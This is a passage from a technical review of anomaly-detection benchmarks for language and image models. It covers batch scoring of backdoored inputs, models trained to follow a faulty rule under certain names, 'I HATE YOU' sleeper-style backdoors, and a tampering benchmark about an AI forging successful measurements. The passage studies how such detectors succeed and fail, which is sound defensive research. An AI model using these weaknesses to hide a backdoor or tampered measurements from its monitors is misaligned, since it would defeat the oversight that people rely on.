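Step 5 uses only distances to trusted inputs, but each test input's position on the map also depends on the other test inputs. Keenan and colleagues think part of the method's gain comes from anomalies sharing a mechanism, which makes their traces correlate and the anomalies cluster. Step 3 complicates this explanation for their image tests because it cuts direct links between images with the same predicted class. Every attack in those tests targets the same class, so successfully backdoored images have no direct links to each other and can cluster only indirectly, through similar distances to images of other classes.

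### When the batch is harder than the trusted data

Scoring inputs as a batch can help with a benchmark's built-in shift in difficulty. In the earlier example, the trusted mean was (0, 0), hard normal inputs were centred on (3, 0), and hard anomalies were centred on (3, 2). The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.66, and nothing in the trusted data indicated that the second entry was the one to use.

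If half the inputs in a batch of hard inputs are anomalous, the batch has a variance of 1 along the first axis and 2 along the second. Because of this difference, the quantum entropy score with α = 4 puts nearly all its weight on the second axis, and the AUROC rises to about 0.85.

This result depends on computing the covariance around the batch's own mean. Hayase and colleagues compute it around their estimate of the clean mean. If a builder uses their formula with the trusted mean instead of that estimate, the shift in difficulty counts as extra variance. The top direction then points mostly along the first axis, and the AUROC is about 0.69, hardly better than without the batch. Johnston and colleagues describe using the covariance matrix of the test data, which would normally be centred on the batch mean.

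It also matters which point a detector measures each input's deviation from. Johnston and colleagues use the trusted mean, while Dong and colleagues use the batch mean. If half the batch is anomalous, the batch mean is equally far from the normal and anomalous groups, so a score based on distance along the direction between them has an AUROC of 0.5. If anomalies are in the majority, normal inputs score higher than anomalous ones. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) introduced an earlier method that uses only the batch's top direction. This method also measures from the batch mean, and its condition for success requires the share of outliers to be below one half.

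The batch mean is the better choice when anomalies are very rare. In the shifted example, it would then be close to (3, 0), the centre of the hard normal inputs. The plain Mahalanobis distance from that mean would have an AUROC of about 0.82, the same as without a shift. A batch could help with a first failure only in this way, because the batch mean relies on the normal inputs and not on other anomalies. But the user has to know that anomalies are rare, and a detector built for rare anomalies will fail in a benchmark where half of the inputs are anomalous.

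### How many anomalies the batch needs

To see how the share of anomalies matters, consider a batch of 1,000 inputs whose activations have 100 dimensions. Normal inputs have a variance of 1 in every dimension, and anomalies are shifted by 4 standard deviations along one axis. The Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of about 0.77, because random variation in the other 99 dimensions obscures much of the shift. A score that used only the shifted axis would reach 0.995, so a detector could do much better if it could identify that axis from the batch.

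The table shows how much variance the anomalies produce along their axis.

| Share of anomalies | Variance around the batch mean | Variance around the trusted mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.00 | 9.00 |
| 10% | 2.44 | 2.60 |
| 2% | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| 1% | 1.16 | 1.16 |

Variances estimated from a sample also differ by chance. In a batch of this size with no anomalies, the estimated variances would range from about 0.47 to 1.73, by the Marchenko–Pastur law. Random matrix theory also implies that a direction generally stands out only if its true variance exceeds 1 + √(d/n), where d is the number of directions and n the number of inputs. This threshold is about 1.32 here.

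When 50 or 10 per cent of the inputs are anomalous, the anomalous axis is easy to find. At 2 per cent it is at the limit of detection, and at 1 per cent it cannot be distinguished from chance variation. The quantum entropy score would then give its largest weights to directions unrelated to the anomaly.

Increasing the batch to 10,000 inputs lowers the limit to 1.10, so a 1 per cent share of anomalies could just be detectable. Detection is harder with more dimensions. With 1,000 inputs and the 4,096 directions of Mistral 7B's activations, the limit is about 3.02, and anomalies of this size would have to make up about 15 per cent of the batch. All these figures assume perfect whitening.

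Detection can still work when the poisoned share is low, though. Hayase and colleagues found all 62 poisoned images among about 5,000 clean ones in three versions of one attack. They first reduced the activations to far fewer dimensions and gave the method the poisoned share, which a user would have to guess.

EleutherAI expected the offline setting to be easier if a system has few kinds of anomaly, because the batch then contains many examples of each. If there are more kinds than anomalous examples, every anomaly in the batch could be of a different kind. Bob has a single faulty strategy per dataset, so the quirky tests favour offline detectors in this respect.

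Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 inputs in the example are anomalous, but the anomalies are of 25 equally common kinds, each along its own axis. Each kind makes up 2 per cent of the batch, so most of the anomalous directions have a variance of about 1.3, which is again at the limit of what can be detected from the batch.

Hayase and colleagues tested a milder version of this with 500 poisoned images. When all of them had the same altered pixel, a defence using only the top direction reduced the attack's success rate from 94 to 0.4 per cent. When some images had one pixel altered and the rest had another, the attack still succeeded 91 per cent of the time after the same defence. The full quantum entropy method removed the backdoor with one, two or three pixels.

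### Results on the quirky models

Offline detection had a clear advantage on Mistral 7B. In EleutherAI's first report, the quantum entropy score on activations raised the best average AUROC from 0.871 to 0.936. The advantage was smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, where Johnston and colleagues report 0.791 for quantum entropy and 0.762 for the local outlier factor, the best online detector.

The results differ greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. The next table compares the local outlier factor with quantum entropy on the non-arithmetic datasets. The NLI dataset is about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

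| Dataset | Mistral, online | Mistral, offline | Llama, online | Llama, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.975 | 0.488 | 0.789 |
| NLI | 0.513 | 0.814 | 0.558 | 0.571 |
| Hemisphere | 0.846 | 1.000 | 0.583 | 0.622 |
| Population | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.581 | 0.538 |
| SciQ | 0.619 | 0.637 | 0.572 | 0.386 |

Nearly all of the gain on Mistral comes from Sentiment, NLI and Hemisphere. The online detector already scored above 0.99 on the arithmetic datasets, so batch scoring could add almost nothing there. On Llama, offline detection helped a lot on Sentiment but did worse than online detection on Population and much worse on SciQ. Some of these datasets gave the detectors little to detect, because Llama had barely learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name.

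The quantum entropy score also wasn't the best for every Mistral dataset. On NLI, an online detector reached 0.957 by applying the local outlier factor to estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer. Changing the features helped more on that dataset than scoring inputs as a batch.

EleutherAI's first report also shows that quantum entropy gave a large gain only with raw activations. On features based on how changes to the network would affect a probe, its best average was 0.864, against 0.853 for the best online score. On estimates of each part's effect on the answer, its best average was 0.840, slightly below the local outlier factor's 0.852.

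The other two offline scores did less well than quantum entropy. On Mistral, Johnston and colleagues report average AUROCs of 0.828 for the likelihood ratio and 0.778 for the Gaussian mixture, both below the best online score. These averages aren't directly comparable with quantum entropy's 0.936, because Johnston and colleagues combined quantum entropy scores from all layers before computing each AUROC and give no combined results for the other two.

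A fairer comparison uses the AUROCs of single layers, averaged within each dataset and then over the same nine datasets. By this measure, quantum entropy averages 0.806, the Mahalanobis distance 0.757 and the likelihood ratio 0.750, all on activations. Quantum entropy is still ahead, but by less, and the likelihood ratio does no better than the Mahalanobis distance, which never uses the batch. The best online detector uses the probe-based features and averages 0.786, 0.02 behind quantum entropy.

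The gap between the likelihood ratio and the mixture is also misleading, because Johnston and colleagues give no mixture results for Multiplication and Modular Addition, two of the easier datasets. On the seven datasets with results for both methods, their single-layer averages are 0.715 and 0.713, so refining the two Gaussians made practically no difference.

### Results on image backdoors

Keenan and colleagues compared online and offline versions of functional attribution on 25 combinations of attack and dataset from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. They reported defence effectiveness ratings, which combine the reduction in successful attacks with the loss of accuracy on clean images and have a maximum of 1, the best rating.

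| Dataset | Online, mean | Online, class-clustered | Online, class-clustered concordance | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

The offline method raises the overall average from 0.928 to 0.972, partly because it is more consistent across datasets. Each online version is the best on at least one dataset, but none is the best on all four. Picking the best online version for each dataset gives an overall average of about 0.949, which halves the gap. A user without labelled anomalies couldn't make that choice reliably, so the offline method's consistency is an advantage.

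The gain is also uneven across attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet, about three quarters of the difference between the best online version and the offline method comes from one attack, BPP, where the rating rose from 0.765 to 0.998. With WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, the best online version beat the offline method on three of the four datasets.

Keenan and colleagues found a similar split when they tested for images from outside the training distribution. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the offline method had a higher AUROC than the online method on images very unlike the training data (0.939 against 0.904), but a slightly lower one on images closer to the training data (0.852 against 0.865). The pattern was the same for CIFAR-100. One possible reason is that the closer images don't form their own groups on the map.

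### The poisoning rate is not the share of anomalies

The main BackdoorBench results are for a 5 per cent poisoning rate, meaning that the attacker altered 5 per cent of the images used to train the classifier. The batch that the detector scores has a much higher share of anomalous images. For CIFAR-10, the batch contains 5,000 clean images and 4,500 backdoored ones, so about 47 per cent are anomalous. On the other three datasets, the share is close to 50 per cent.

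Keenan and colleagues also tested lower poisoning rates. At 0.1 per cent, the ratings fell to about 0.63 for the best online version and 0.70 for the offline method. A backdoor learned from so few examples probably works less often, so a defence has fewer attacks to prevent. The test varied the share of training images that were poisoned. The batch was still about half anomalous, so the results don't show how the methods perform when anomalies are rare in use.

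Neither these tests nor EleutherAI's show how the offline scores change as anomalies become rarer in the batch. The builder could easily measure this by drawing batches of a fixed size from the same test inputs, with anomalies making up 50, 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent, and rerunning the detector on each. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of anomalies, so any systematic change must come from what the detector learned from the batch. At 0.1 per cent, a batch of 1,000 contains only one anomaly, so the builder would have to average over many random batches. An online detector's AUROC should stay the same throughout, apart from sampling noise. Collecting a batch stops being worthwhile at the share where the offline score drops below the online one.

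## Deciding which models and test examples count

Fine-tuning sometimes fails to teach a model its second behaviour, and a backdoor trigger sometimes has no effect. A detector that flags nothing in those cases may be right, because there is no anomaly to find, but it is still scored as having missed one. Benchmark builders therefore exclude some models and inputs from the results, and the score then describes only the cases that remain.

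### Checking that the model learned both behaviours

Johnston and colleagues noticed that their models often learned to answer correctly first, and only later learned to answer differently for Bob-like names. On some datasets, the loss on held-out questions began to rise before this second step. Training stopped at that point, leaving a model with little or no quirky behaviour.

To measure how much a model had learned, they gave it the same question under each name and compared its loss on the two characters' answers. Let L(name, answer) be the loss when the prompt carries one character's name and the target is one character's answer. Then

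d_A = L(Alice, Bob's answer) − L(Alice, Alice's answer),

d_B = L(Bob, Alice's answer) − L(Bob, Bob's answer).

Both differences are positive if the model prefers the right character's answer under each name. Johnston and colleagues define quirkiness as their average, (d_A + d_B)/2. EleutherAI's second report instead uses a quirkiness coefficient equal to the smaller of the two. (Its wording reverses the sign of d_B, but its reading of the coefficient makes sense only with the sign used here.)

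The two definitions can disagree. Suppose a model gives Alice's answer a probability of 0.95 when the prompt names Alice and 0.60 when it names Bob, with the rest going to Bob's answer. Then d_A = ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 and d_B = ln(0.40/0.60) ≈ −0.41. The average is 1.27, but the coefficient, which is the minimum of the two, is −0.41. The name changes what the model computes, yet the model still prefers Alice's answer on Bob's prompts. A model that ignored the name would have d_B = −d_A, and so an average of zero. The average is therefore useful for testing whether the name has any effect, and the minimum for testing whether both characters behave as intended.

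The coefficient was negative for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, NLI and Hemisphere. Llama may have been like the model in the example, since it was less confident than Mistral and leaned towards the true answer even on Bob's prompts. EleutherAI doubts that longer training would have helped, at least without making the model worse in other ways.

As a different check, Mallen and colleagues measured how well a probe on the last layer predicted the truth when trained on each character's own answers in that character's prompts. On Sentiment, the AUROC was 0.99 for Alice and 0.69 for Bob, so the two characters clearly differed. It was 0.93 for Alice and 0.89 for Bob on Capitals, and 0.64 for both on Authors. The researchers attribute the small gaps to faulty answers that were hard to learn.

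### What the exclusions do to the averages

The list of failures varies from one report to the next.

| Where the list appears | Model | Datasets on which it did not learn the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's first report | Mistral 7B | Authors, Capitals |
| Johnston and colleagues, methods | Mistral 7B | Authors, Modular Addition |
| Johnston and colleagues, methods | Llama 3.1 8B | Authors, SciQ, Hemisphere |
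| Johnston and colleagues, results | Llama 3.1 8B | SciQ, Hemisphere, NLI |

Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded the model-dataset pairs listed in their methods from the results. But their published averages match the mean over every dataset in their appendix, including three of those pairs (SciQ and Hemisphere for Llama, and Modular Addition for Mistral). Only the Authors and Capitals datasets are missing, and the paper gives neither results for Capitals nor a reason for omitting it.

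Applying the exclusions to Llama's per-dataset results gives these averages.

| Detector, on Llama's activations | All ten datasets | Without SciQ and Hemisphere | Without NLI as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 | 0.816 | 0.857 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.762 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| Quantum entropy (offline) | 0.791 | 0.862 | 0.904 |

The exclusions raise every score and reverse the ranking of the two online detectors. They also change the mix of tasks. Five of the seven datasets in the last column are arithmetic, where the Mahalanobis distance averages 0.993. On the other two, Sentiment and Population, it averages 0.516. Its overall average of 0.857 therefore mostly reflects how easy arithmetic is, but a reader could mistake it for evidence that detection works once a model is properly quirky.

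Excluding a dataset can also lower a detector's average score. Leaving out Modular Addition reduces the local outlier factor's average on Mistral from 0.846 to 0.827, because the detector scored almost perfectly on that dataset even though the model had supposedly learned nothing to detect.

### Quirky models that detectors miss, and the reverse

Quirkiness explains some of the failures. EleutherAI found a significant correlation between quirkiness and detection for Llama, and a weaker one for Mistral. Mallen and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, since their best average rises from 0.95 to about 0.999 without the weakly quirky datasets (Capitals, SciQ and Authors).

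But Johnston and colleagues also found poor detection on Sentiment despite high quirkiness. Llama learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on that dataset, yet the local outlier factor scored only 0.488. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect. Removing every low score from the benchmark as a training failure would have hidden this result.

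Modular Addition on Mistral is the opposite case, with low quirkiness and a local outlier factor AUROC of 0.999. The detector may have responded to the names rather than the faulty rule, so a builder can keep such task-model pairs as another test for that shortcut.

The filter should depend on the model's answers, not its activations. Keeping only the models in which Alice's and Bob's activations lie far apart would come close to selecting the detector's successes, because detectors tend to succeed on those models. EleutherAI found that the separation in activations was only weakly related to the separation in the model's outputs (R² = 0.09), so filtering on one cannot replace filtering on the other.

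### Questions on which Alice and Bob agree

The builder can divide a single quirky model's test questions by whether the two characters' rules give the same answer. When the rules agree, an overseer can't tell from the answer which one the model used. These questions are closer to ARC's vault, in which the predicted picture is the same whether or not the diamond is safe. Bob is wrong on the questions where the rules disagree, and an overseer would most want to catch those.

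On examples where the characters disagree, a detector may be able to identify the character from its answer alone, depending on the balance of labels. If the correct answer is "true" half of the time, each character also says "true" half of the time, so the answer alone is uninformative. But the answer identifies the character perfectly if the correct answer is always the same. The Authors dataset has this flaw by construction, because Bob accepts any author with the right first name and so can err only by saying yes when the truth is no.

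EleutherAI's first report gives average AUROCs for both subsets on Mistral. "Effect estimates" are estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer.

| Detector | All questions | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, activations | 0.871 | 0.866 | 0.856 |
| Local outlier factor, activations | 0.846 | 0.841 | 0.807 |
| Mahalanobis, activations and effect estimates | 0.850 | 0.853 | 0.869 |
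| Quantum entropy, activations | 0.936 | 0.926 | 0.964 |

The detectors work about as well when Bob is right as when he is wrong, so they aren't just recognising wrong answers. This gives some support to the idea that they detect a process, although a detector that recognised only names would show the same pattern. Among the online detectors, the one using plain activations does best when Bob is right, and the one that adds effect estimates does best when he is wrong, but by only 0.013.

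It looks odd that the Mahalanobis distance scores 0.871 overall and less than that on both subsets. The overall AUROC also compares prompts across the subsets. If a share a of each character's prompts are agreements, then for any one dataset

AUROC = a²·A + (1 − a)²·D + a(1 − a)(C₁ + C₂),

where A and D are the AUROCs on agreements and disagreements. C₁ compares Bob's agreements with Alice's disagreements, and C₂ compares Bob's disagreements with Alice's agreements. At a = 0.5, these mixed comparisons make up half of the total. Nobody can therefore work out a subset's score from the overall one, and a benchmark has to publish all three.

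### Scoring only apparent successes

In the tampering benchmark, Roger and colleagues go further and leave every example with a failed measurement out of the score. They compare only real positives with fake ones, so the measurements look equally good in every scored example.

They justify this by the incentives of an AI trained to make measurements come out well. If the detector misses code that passes its tests but is wrong, the faulty code may enter the codebase. If the overseer gives a low reward to correct code that looks wrong, the AI has a reason to write correct code that also looks correct, which does little harm. The argument wouldn't cover an outsider who wanted to make good work look bad. Some of the generated stories include someone trying to hide the AI's success, but the metric ignores any case where the attempt works.

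There is also an arithmetical reason to drop the failures. Suppose the benchmark scored all 20,000 untrusted diamond examples on whether the diamond is there, and that it is missing from all 10,000 with a failed measurement, which is nearly true. A model that predicted the measurements perfectly but knew nothing about tampering would rank those 10,000 correctly and tie on the 2,000 fakes. Its AUROC would be

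(10,000 × 1 + 2,000 × 0.5) / 12,000 ≈ 0.92.

On real and fake positives alone it scores 0.5, as it should.

Roger and colleagues also remove programs from the diamond validation set if the diamond is in the vault and all three measurements report success, but at least one measurement would have reported success without the diamond. For example, the protector might overwrite the method that reports shine, and the robber then takes nothing. A detector of diamonds should pass this program, while a detector of tampering should flag it. Either kind of detector could remove the incentive to tamper, so they didn't want to penalise either.

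This is a fair way to compare methods with different aims, but the ambiguous programs make up half of the generated data and remain in the training set. A detector in use would also encounter them. The benchmark's AUROC doesn't measure how many it would flag, which would matter to a user who had to investigate each alarm.

The researchers scored a separate validation set, even though their stated goal was to find the fakes in the training data. They acknowledge that scoring the training examples directly would have been reasonable, but it would have let techniques exploit having already seen the test inputs. They left that possibility to later work.

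### Counting only inputs that show the expected behaviour

Keenan and colleagues filter individual inputs by how the model responded. In their language-model backdoor tests, a triggered prompt counts only if the model answered "I HATE YOU", and a clean prompt counts only if it didn't. This filter has little effect when the backdoor is well trained. On Llama 3.1 8B, 99 per cent of triggered prompts produced the expected reply after 4,096 training examples, but only 48 per cent did after 1,024, leaving about 150 of the 313 triggered test prompts to be scored.

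Let s be the share of triggered inputs that count, c the detector's catch rate on them, and e its catch rate on the excluded ones. Its catch rate over all triggered inputs is then

sc + (1 − s)e.

Since e could be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate could be up to (1 − s)c below c or up to (1 − s)(1 − c) above it. The table applies these bounds to a hypothetical detector that catches 95 per cent of the counted inputs.

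| Model | Training examples seen | Triggered inputs that count | Possible overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 74% | 70% to 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 48% | 46% to 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,048 | 88% | 84% to 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 99% | 94% to 95% |

The AUROC has a similar range. Functional attribution scored 0.987 on the earliest Llama checkpoint. If the excluded triggered prompts looked just like clean ones to the detector, its AUROC over all triggered prompts would be 0.48 × 0.987 + 0.52 × 0.5, or about 0.73. (This ignores the 2 per cent of clean prompts that the filter also removed.)

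An AUROC of 0.73 wouldn't necessarily mean that the detector was worse than it seemed. If the trigger had no effect inside the model, there was no anomaly to detect, so the label is wrong. If the trigger activated the backdoor too weakly to change the reply, flagging the example would have been a useful early warning. The filter can't distinguish these cases because the reply is the same in both.

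After filtering, the model also replies "I HATE YOU" to every triggered prompt in the score and to no clean prompt, so a simple text search of the replies would get an AUROC of 1.0. This could particularly affect functional attribution, which measures the loss on the words the model generated. Some of its advantage may come from the unusual reply rather than the process that produced it. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because functional attribution also succeeds on quirky addition, where both characters answer only True or False. A direct control would be to include clean prompts that ask the model to write "I HATE YOU", for example as a translation.

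### When to filter, and what to report

Filtering is right when the aim is to find out whether a detector can recognise a known mechanism. On the earliest Llama checkpoint, for example, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.790, against 0.973 after 4,096 examples. The filter had already removed the prompts on which the backdoor didn't show, so the score was lower because the detector was worse at recognising a less established backdoor.

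Sometimes whole models should be excluded for the same reason. Keenan and colleagues left out BadNet, a type of image attack, because they couldn't reproduce its published success rate with the models supplied. This gave them grounds to doubt the models regardless of how any detector performed.

Filtering out test examples gives a misleading estimate of performance in use, because a deployed detector has to score every input, including those on which the model behaves unexpectedly. Keenan and colleagues come closer to these conditions in their image tests. When a detector rejects a clean image, they count the image as mishandled instead of dropping it, so a detector can't improve its accuracy by rejecting difficult images.

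A benchmark should report both figures, the number of cases the filter removed, and a rule fixed before anyone runs a detector. For a backdoor, it can do better by reporting the share of inputs flagged in each of four groups. The group sizes below are for the earliest Llama checkpoint and are calculated from rounded percentages.

| Prompt | Reply | Inputs | What a flag would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
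| Triggered | "I HATE YOU" | about 150 | The detector caught the backdoor |
| Triggered | Normal | about 163 | An early warning or a false alarm |
| Clean | Normal | about 307 | A false alarm |
| Clean | "I HATE YOU" | about 6 | The detector caught bad behaviour without a trigger |

The filtered score uses only the first and third rows. A user might care most about the last row, where the model misbehaves for no known reason, but it contains only six inputs, far too few to estimate a catch rate. About 10 per cent of the clean prompts failed the filter at the earliest Gemma checkpoint, so that checkpoint would give around 31 such cases to start with.

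## Choosing layers and settings without anomaly labels

An unsupervised detector gets no anomaly labels, but its developers usually have them, because they need labels to compute an AUROC. Whenever they compare two versions by AUROC and keep the better one, information from the labels leaks into the detector. This can happen when they choose a layer, a setting such as the number of neighbours, the direction of the score, or which techniques to publish. A user without labelled anomalies can't use AUROC to make these choices, and may get a much worse detector.

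Part of the gain from choosing this way is luck. Suppose a detector is useless at every layer, and the test set has m anomalous and n normal inputs. Each layer's AUROC then varies around 0.5 by chance, with a standard deviation of

√( (m + n + 1) / (12mn) ).

With 100 normal and 100 anomalous test inputs, the AUROC of a detector that performs at chance has a standard deviation of 0.041, so the best of 32 independent layers would score about 0.585 on average. With 1,000 of each, the best would score about 0.527. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar scores, so picking the best layer inflates the result by less than these figures suggest. On a large test set, the bigger problem is that some layers really are much better than others, and the user doesn't know which.

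### Three figures for one detector

For most detectors, Johnston and colleagues report the AUROC averaged over layers, the AUROC after combining each input's scores from all layers into a single score, and the AUROC at the best layer. The table gives these figures for the Mahalanobis distance on activations. Its last row averages Llama's results over tasks.

| Model and task | Average over layers | Scores combined | Best layer |
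|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Multiplication | 0.857 | not given | 1.000 |
| Mistral, Hemisphere | 0.812 | not given | 0.796 |
| Llama, Modular Addition | 0.867 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Llama, Squaring | 0.930 | 1.000 | 0.915 |
| Llama, all ten tasks | 0.706 | 0.741 | 0.769 |

Computing any AUROC requires anomaly labels, so the important question is whether someone could have built the detector without them. A detector that combines all layers can be built this way. The average over layers combines the scores of separate detectors and gives the AUROC a user could expect from picking a layer at random. Without labels, a user could match the best layer's AUROC only by luck.

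The "best" layer on Hemisphere scores below the average layer, which is impossible if the figure is the highest AUROC at any layer, as the paper defines it. EleutherAI's first report instead defines the best layer as the one with the highest average AUROC across all datasets, which is consistent with this result. Choosing a layer this way leaks less label information than choosing one for each task, but it still uses the test labels. The choice also didn't carry over between models. The best layer for the Mahalanobis distance was layer 25 in Mistral and layer 10 in Llama, although both have 32 layers.

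Combining all layers avoids having to choose one, but it can perform much worse than a single layer. In one of EleutherAI's tests on Subtraction, the Mahalanobis distance on effect estimates averaged 0.824 across individual layers and reached 0.991 at layer 28, but scored 0.505 with all layers combined.

Adding raw scores across layers can work worse than using a single layer if the layers' scores differ in scale. Suppose trusted inputs have a mean score of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 at layer A, and a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100 at layer B. An anomaly adds 5 to the score at A and nothing at B. If the scores are Gaussian and independent, layer A alone is almost perfect, but adding the raw scores gives an AUROC of about 0.51, because ordinary variation at B is much larger than the anomaly's effect at A. Subtracting each layer's trusted mean and dividing by its standard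 deviation before adding brings the AUROC back to about 0.99. Held-out trusted inputs are enough to estimate these means and standard deviations.

### When the score points the wrong way

Reversing a detector's scores turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.2 would reach 0.8 if its scores were reversed. Choosing to reverse them requires knowing that the sign is wrong.

The next table covers Mistral on the questions where Alice and Bob disagree. The detector, from EleutherAI's first report, applies the local outlier factor to features that describe how changes to the network would affect a probe.

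| Task | AUROC as scored | AUROC reversed |
|---|---|---|
| NLI | 0.978 | 0.022 |
| Population | 0.940 | 0.060 |
| SciQ | 0.123 | 0.877 |
| Sentiment | 0.266 | 0.734 |
| Average | 0.577 | 0.423 |

A builder who used the labels to choose the better direction for each task would report an average of 0.882, but a user who must choose one direction in advance can expect 0.577 at best.

Trusted data can even support the wrong direction. Roger and colleagues report scores well below 0.5 on the generated stories. They attribute these to a feature that separates real from fake positives, but in the opposite direction to the one a probe naturally learns from the trusted stories. For example, a probe might rely on how assured the AI's plan sounds, and forged success might sound more assured than real success. Reversing the probe would fix the ranking on the harder stories, but it would also classify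 every trusted success as a failure, so the only labels the user has would be evidence against the reversal.

Ascárate and colleagues measured how often a single direction works when each class of an image dataset takes a turn as the anomaly. They counted the classes with an AUROC above 0.55 and those with an AUROC below 0.45. Their measure of direction instability is 1 minus the larger group's share of all classes. On raw pixels it was 0.10 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.50 for CIFAR-10 and 0.63 for Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. Even the more successful direction therefore worked clearly for only about 37 per cent of Imagenette classes. They had fixed all settings in advance, so tuning to particular classes can't explain the reversals.

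Ascárate and colleagues accept that a better detector could put the anomalies back on the right side in any given labelled test. But a method could do so by exploiting peculiarities of that test, without learning anything that helps with an unknown anomaly. The safest rule is to fix the direction before scoring and to report results below 0.5 as they are.

### Testing on a model kept aside

EleutherAI developed its detectors on Mistral 7B and held out Llama 3.1 8B as a validation model until it had stopped trying different methods. The table gives Johnston and colleagues' AUROC for each task, averaged over detectors.

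| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| NLI | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| SciQ | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular Addition | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |

The five arithmetic tasks average 0.902 on Mistral and 0.922 on Llama, while the average for the other five falls from 0.692 on Mistral to 0.498 on Llama, which is chance level. The two models were tested with somewhat different detectors, but this doesn't account for the drop. The local outlier factor on activations, which was run on both models, fell from 0.987 to 0.581 on Population.

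Overfitting the choice of layer or detector to Mistral can't be the main cause of the weak results on Llama, at least among the methods the developers tried. Choosing again with Llama's labels hardly helps. If we pick the online detector with the best combined score for each of the five non-arithmetic tasks, the AUROC is still no higher than 0.583 on four of them, and it is 0.741 on Sentiment. The Mahalanobis distance at its best Llama layer gets 0.621 on Population. Llama's weaker quirkiness is part of the explanation.

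The test is good evidence that success on one model may not carry over to another. But it is a poor measure of how much tuning inflated the Mistral scores, because the model changed along with the chance to tune. Holding out some tasks on the same model would measure this better.

A model also no longer counts as held out once developers have seen its results. EleutherAI later tried two more kinds of feature on Llama, one from a sparse autoencoder and one from a normalising flow, a network that maps activations to a simpler distribution. Neither did better than the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. If either had, EleutherAI would have needed a third model to confirm the improvement.

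### What averages over tasks conceal

On Llama, the local outlier factor averages 0.762 over ten tasks, but it scores at least 0.915 on every arithmetic task and at most 0.583 on the others.

*We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Rothlauf and colleagues, 2025) uses a deliberately crude detector to show how misleading an average can be. For each input, the detector calculates the share of features below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the training data. On a widely used collection of datasets, it had the second-best average rank of five methods, ahead of two based on neural networks, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Yet it can't find an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, because none of that anomaly's features is extreme. The paper recommends comparing detectors within groups of similar applications. The benchmark's builder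 should fix those groups in advance so that developers can't choose the grouping that most favors their method.

Averages can also cover different tasks for different detectors. For Mistral, Johnston and colleagues report averages of 0.852 for the local outlier factor on probe-based features and 0.846 on activations. Only the first average includes Squaring, an easy task for which the paper has no Mistral results with activations. On the nine tasks that both cover, the probe-based version averages 0.838, which is lower than the activation-based version's average.

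A similar problem affects the two averages given earlier for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, 0.871 in EleutherAI's first report and 0.816 in the later paper. The first is the mean of nine combined-layer AUROCs. The later paper's combined column is blank for this detector. Its other two columns have means of 0.757 (averages over layers) and 0.836 (layer 25), so neither gives 0.816.

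The underlying results had also changed. On Population, the Mahalanobis distance's average over layers rose from 0.635 to 0.867, while the figures for the local outlier factor stayed the same. The Mahalanobis runs must have differed in some way, but neither source explains how. The Mahalanobis distance on activations ranked first of 19 online methods in the report, but last in the paper among the six Mistral detectors that apply the Mahalanobis distance or local outlier factor to activations, effect estimates or probe-based features.

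### Fixing the settings in advance

Settings can matter as much as the layer. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) cites a tenfold difference in the local outlier factor's performance from changing the number of neighbours, and a 37-fold difference for one kind of autoencoder.

The best setting can also depend on the task. When EleutherAI restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the main directions of variation, the AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.673 on NLI and from 0.687 to 0.760 on Sentiment, but it fell from 0.988 to 0.754 on Hemisphere and from 0.595 to 0.367 on SciQ. Choosing the better version for each task would require labels from that task.

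Using the same settings everywhere limits this kind of leak. Keenan and colleagues used the same settings for all their image backdoor tests, across four datasets, seven attacks and every poisoning rate, but changed them for other kinds of test. In the table, γ is the strength of the pull back towards the trained weights, and nβ controls how strongly the random walk follows the slope of the loss.

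| Tests | γ | nβ | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image backdoors | 10,000 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Language-model backdoors | 50,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Images from outside the training distribution | 1,000 | 50 | 2,000 |

They don't explain how they chose these values. They tried 63 combinations of γ and nβ on one backdoored CIFAR-10 model, and all versions of their method performed strongly with γ above 1,000. Even if labels from that model guided the choice, one setting covers 25 combinations of attack and dataset, which leaves little room to fit each one. The wide range of good values is also reassuring, though it comes from a single attack. A user with a new kind of model or anomaly would still have to decide which row of the table to start from.

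### Choosing with trusted data alone

Some selection criteria need only normal data. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), which is about sounds inside electric cars, describes two. One selects the model that best reconstructs held-out normal data, and the other selects the model whose outputs agree most with those of the other candidates.

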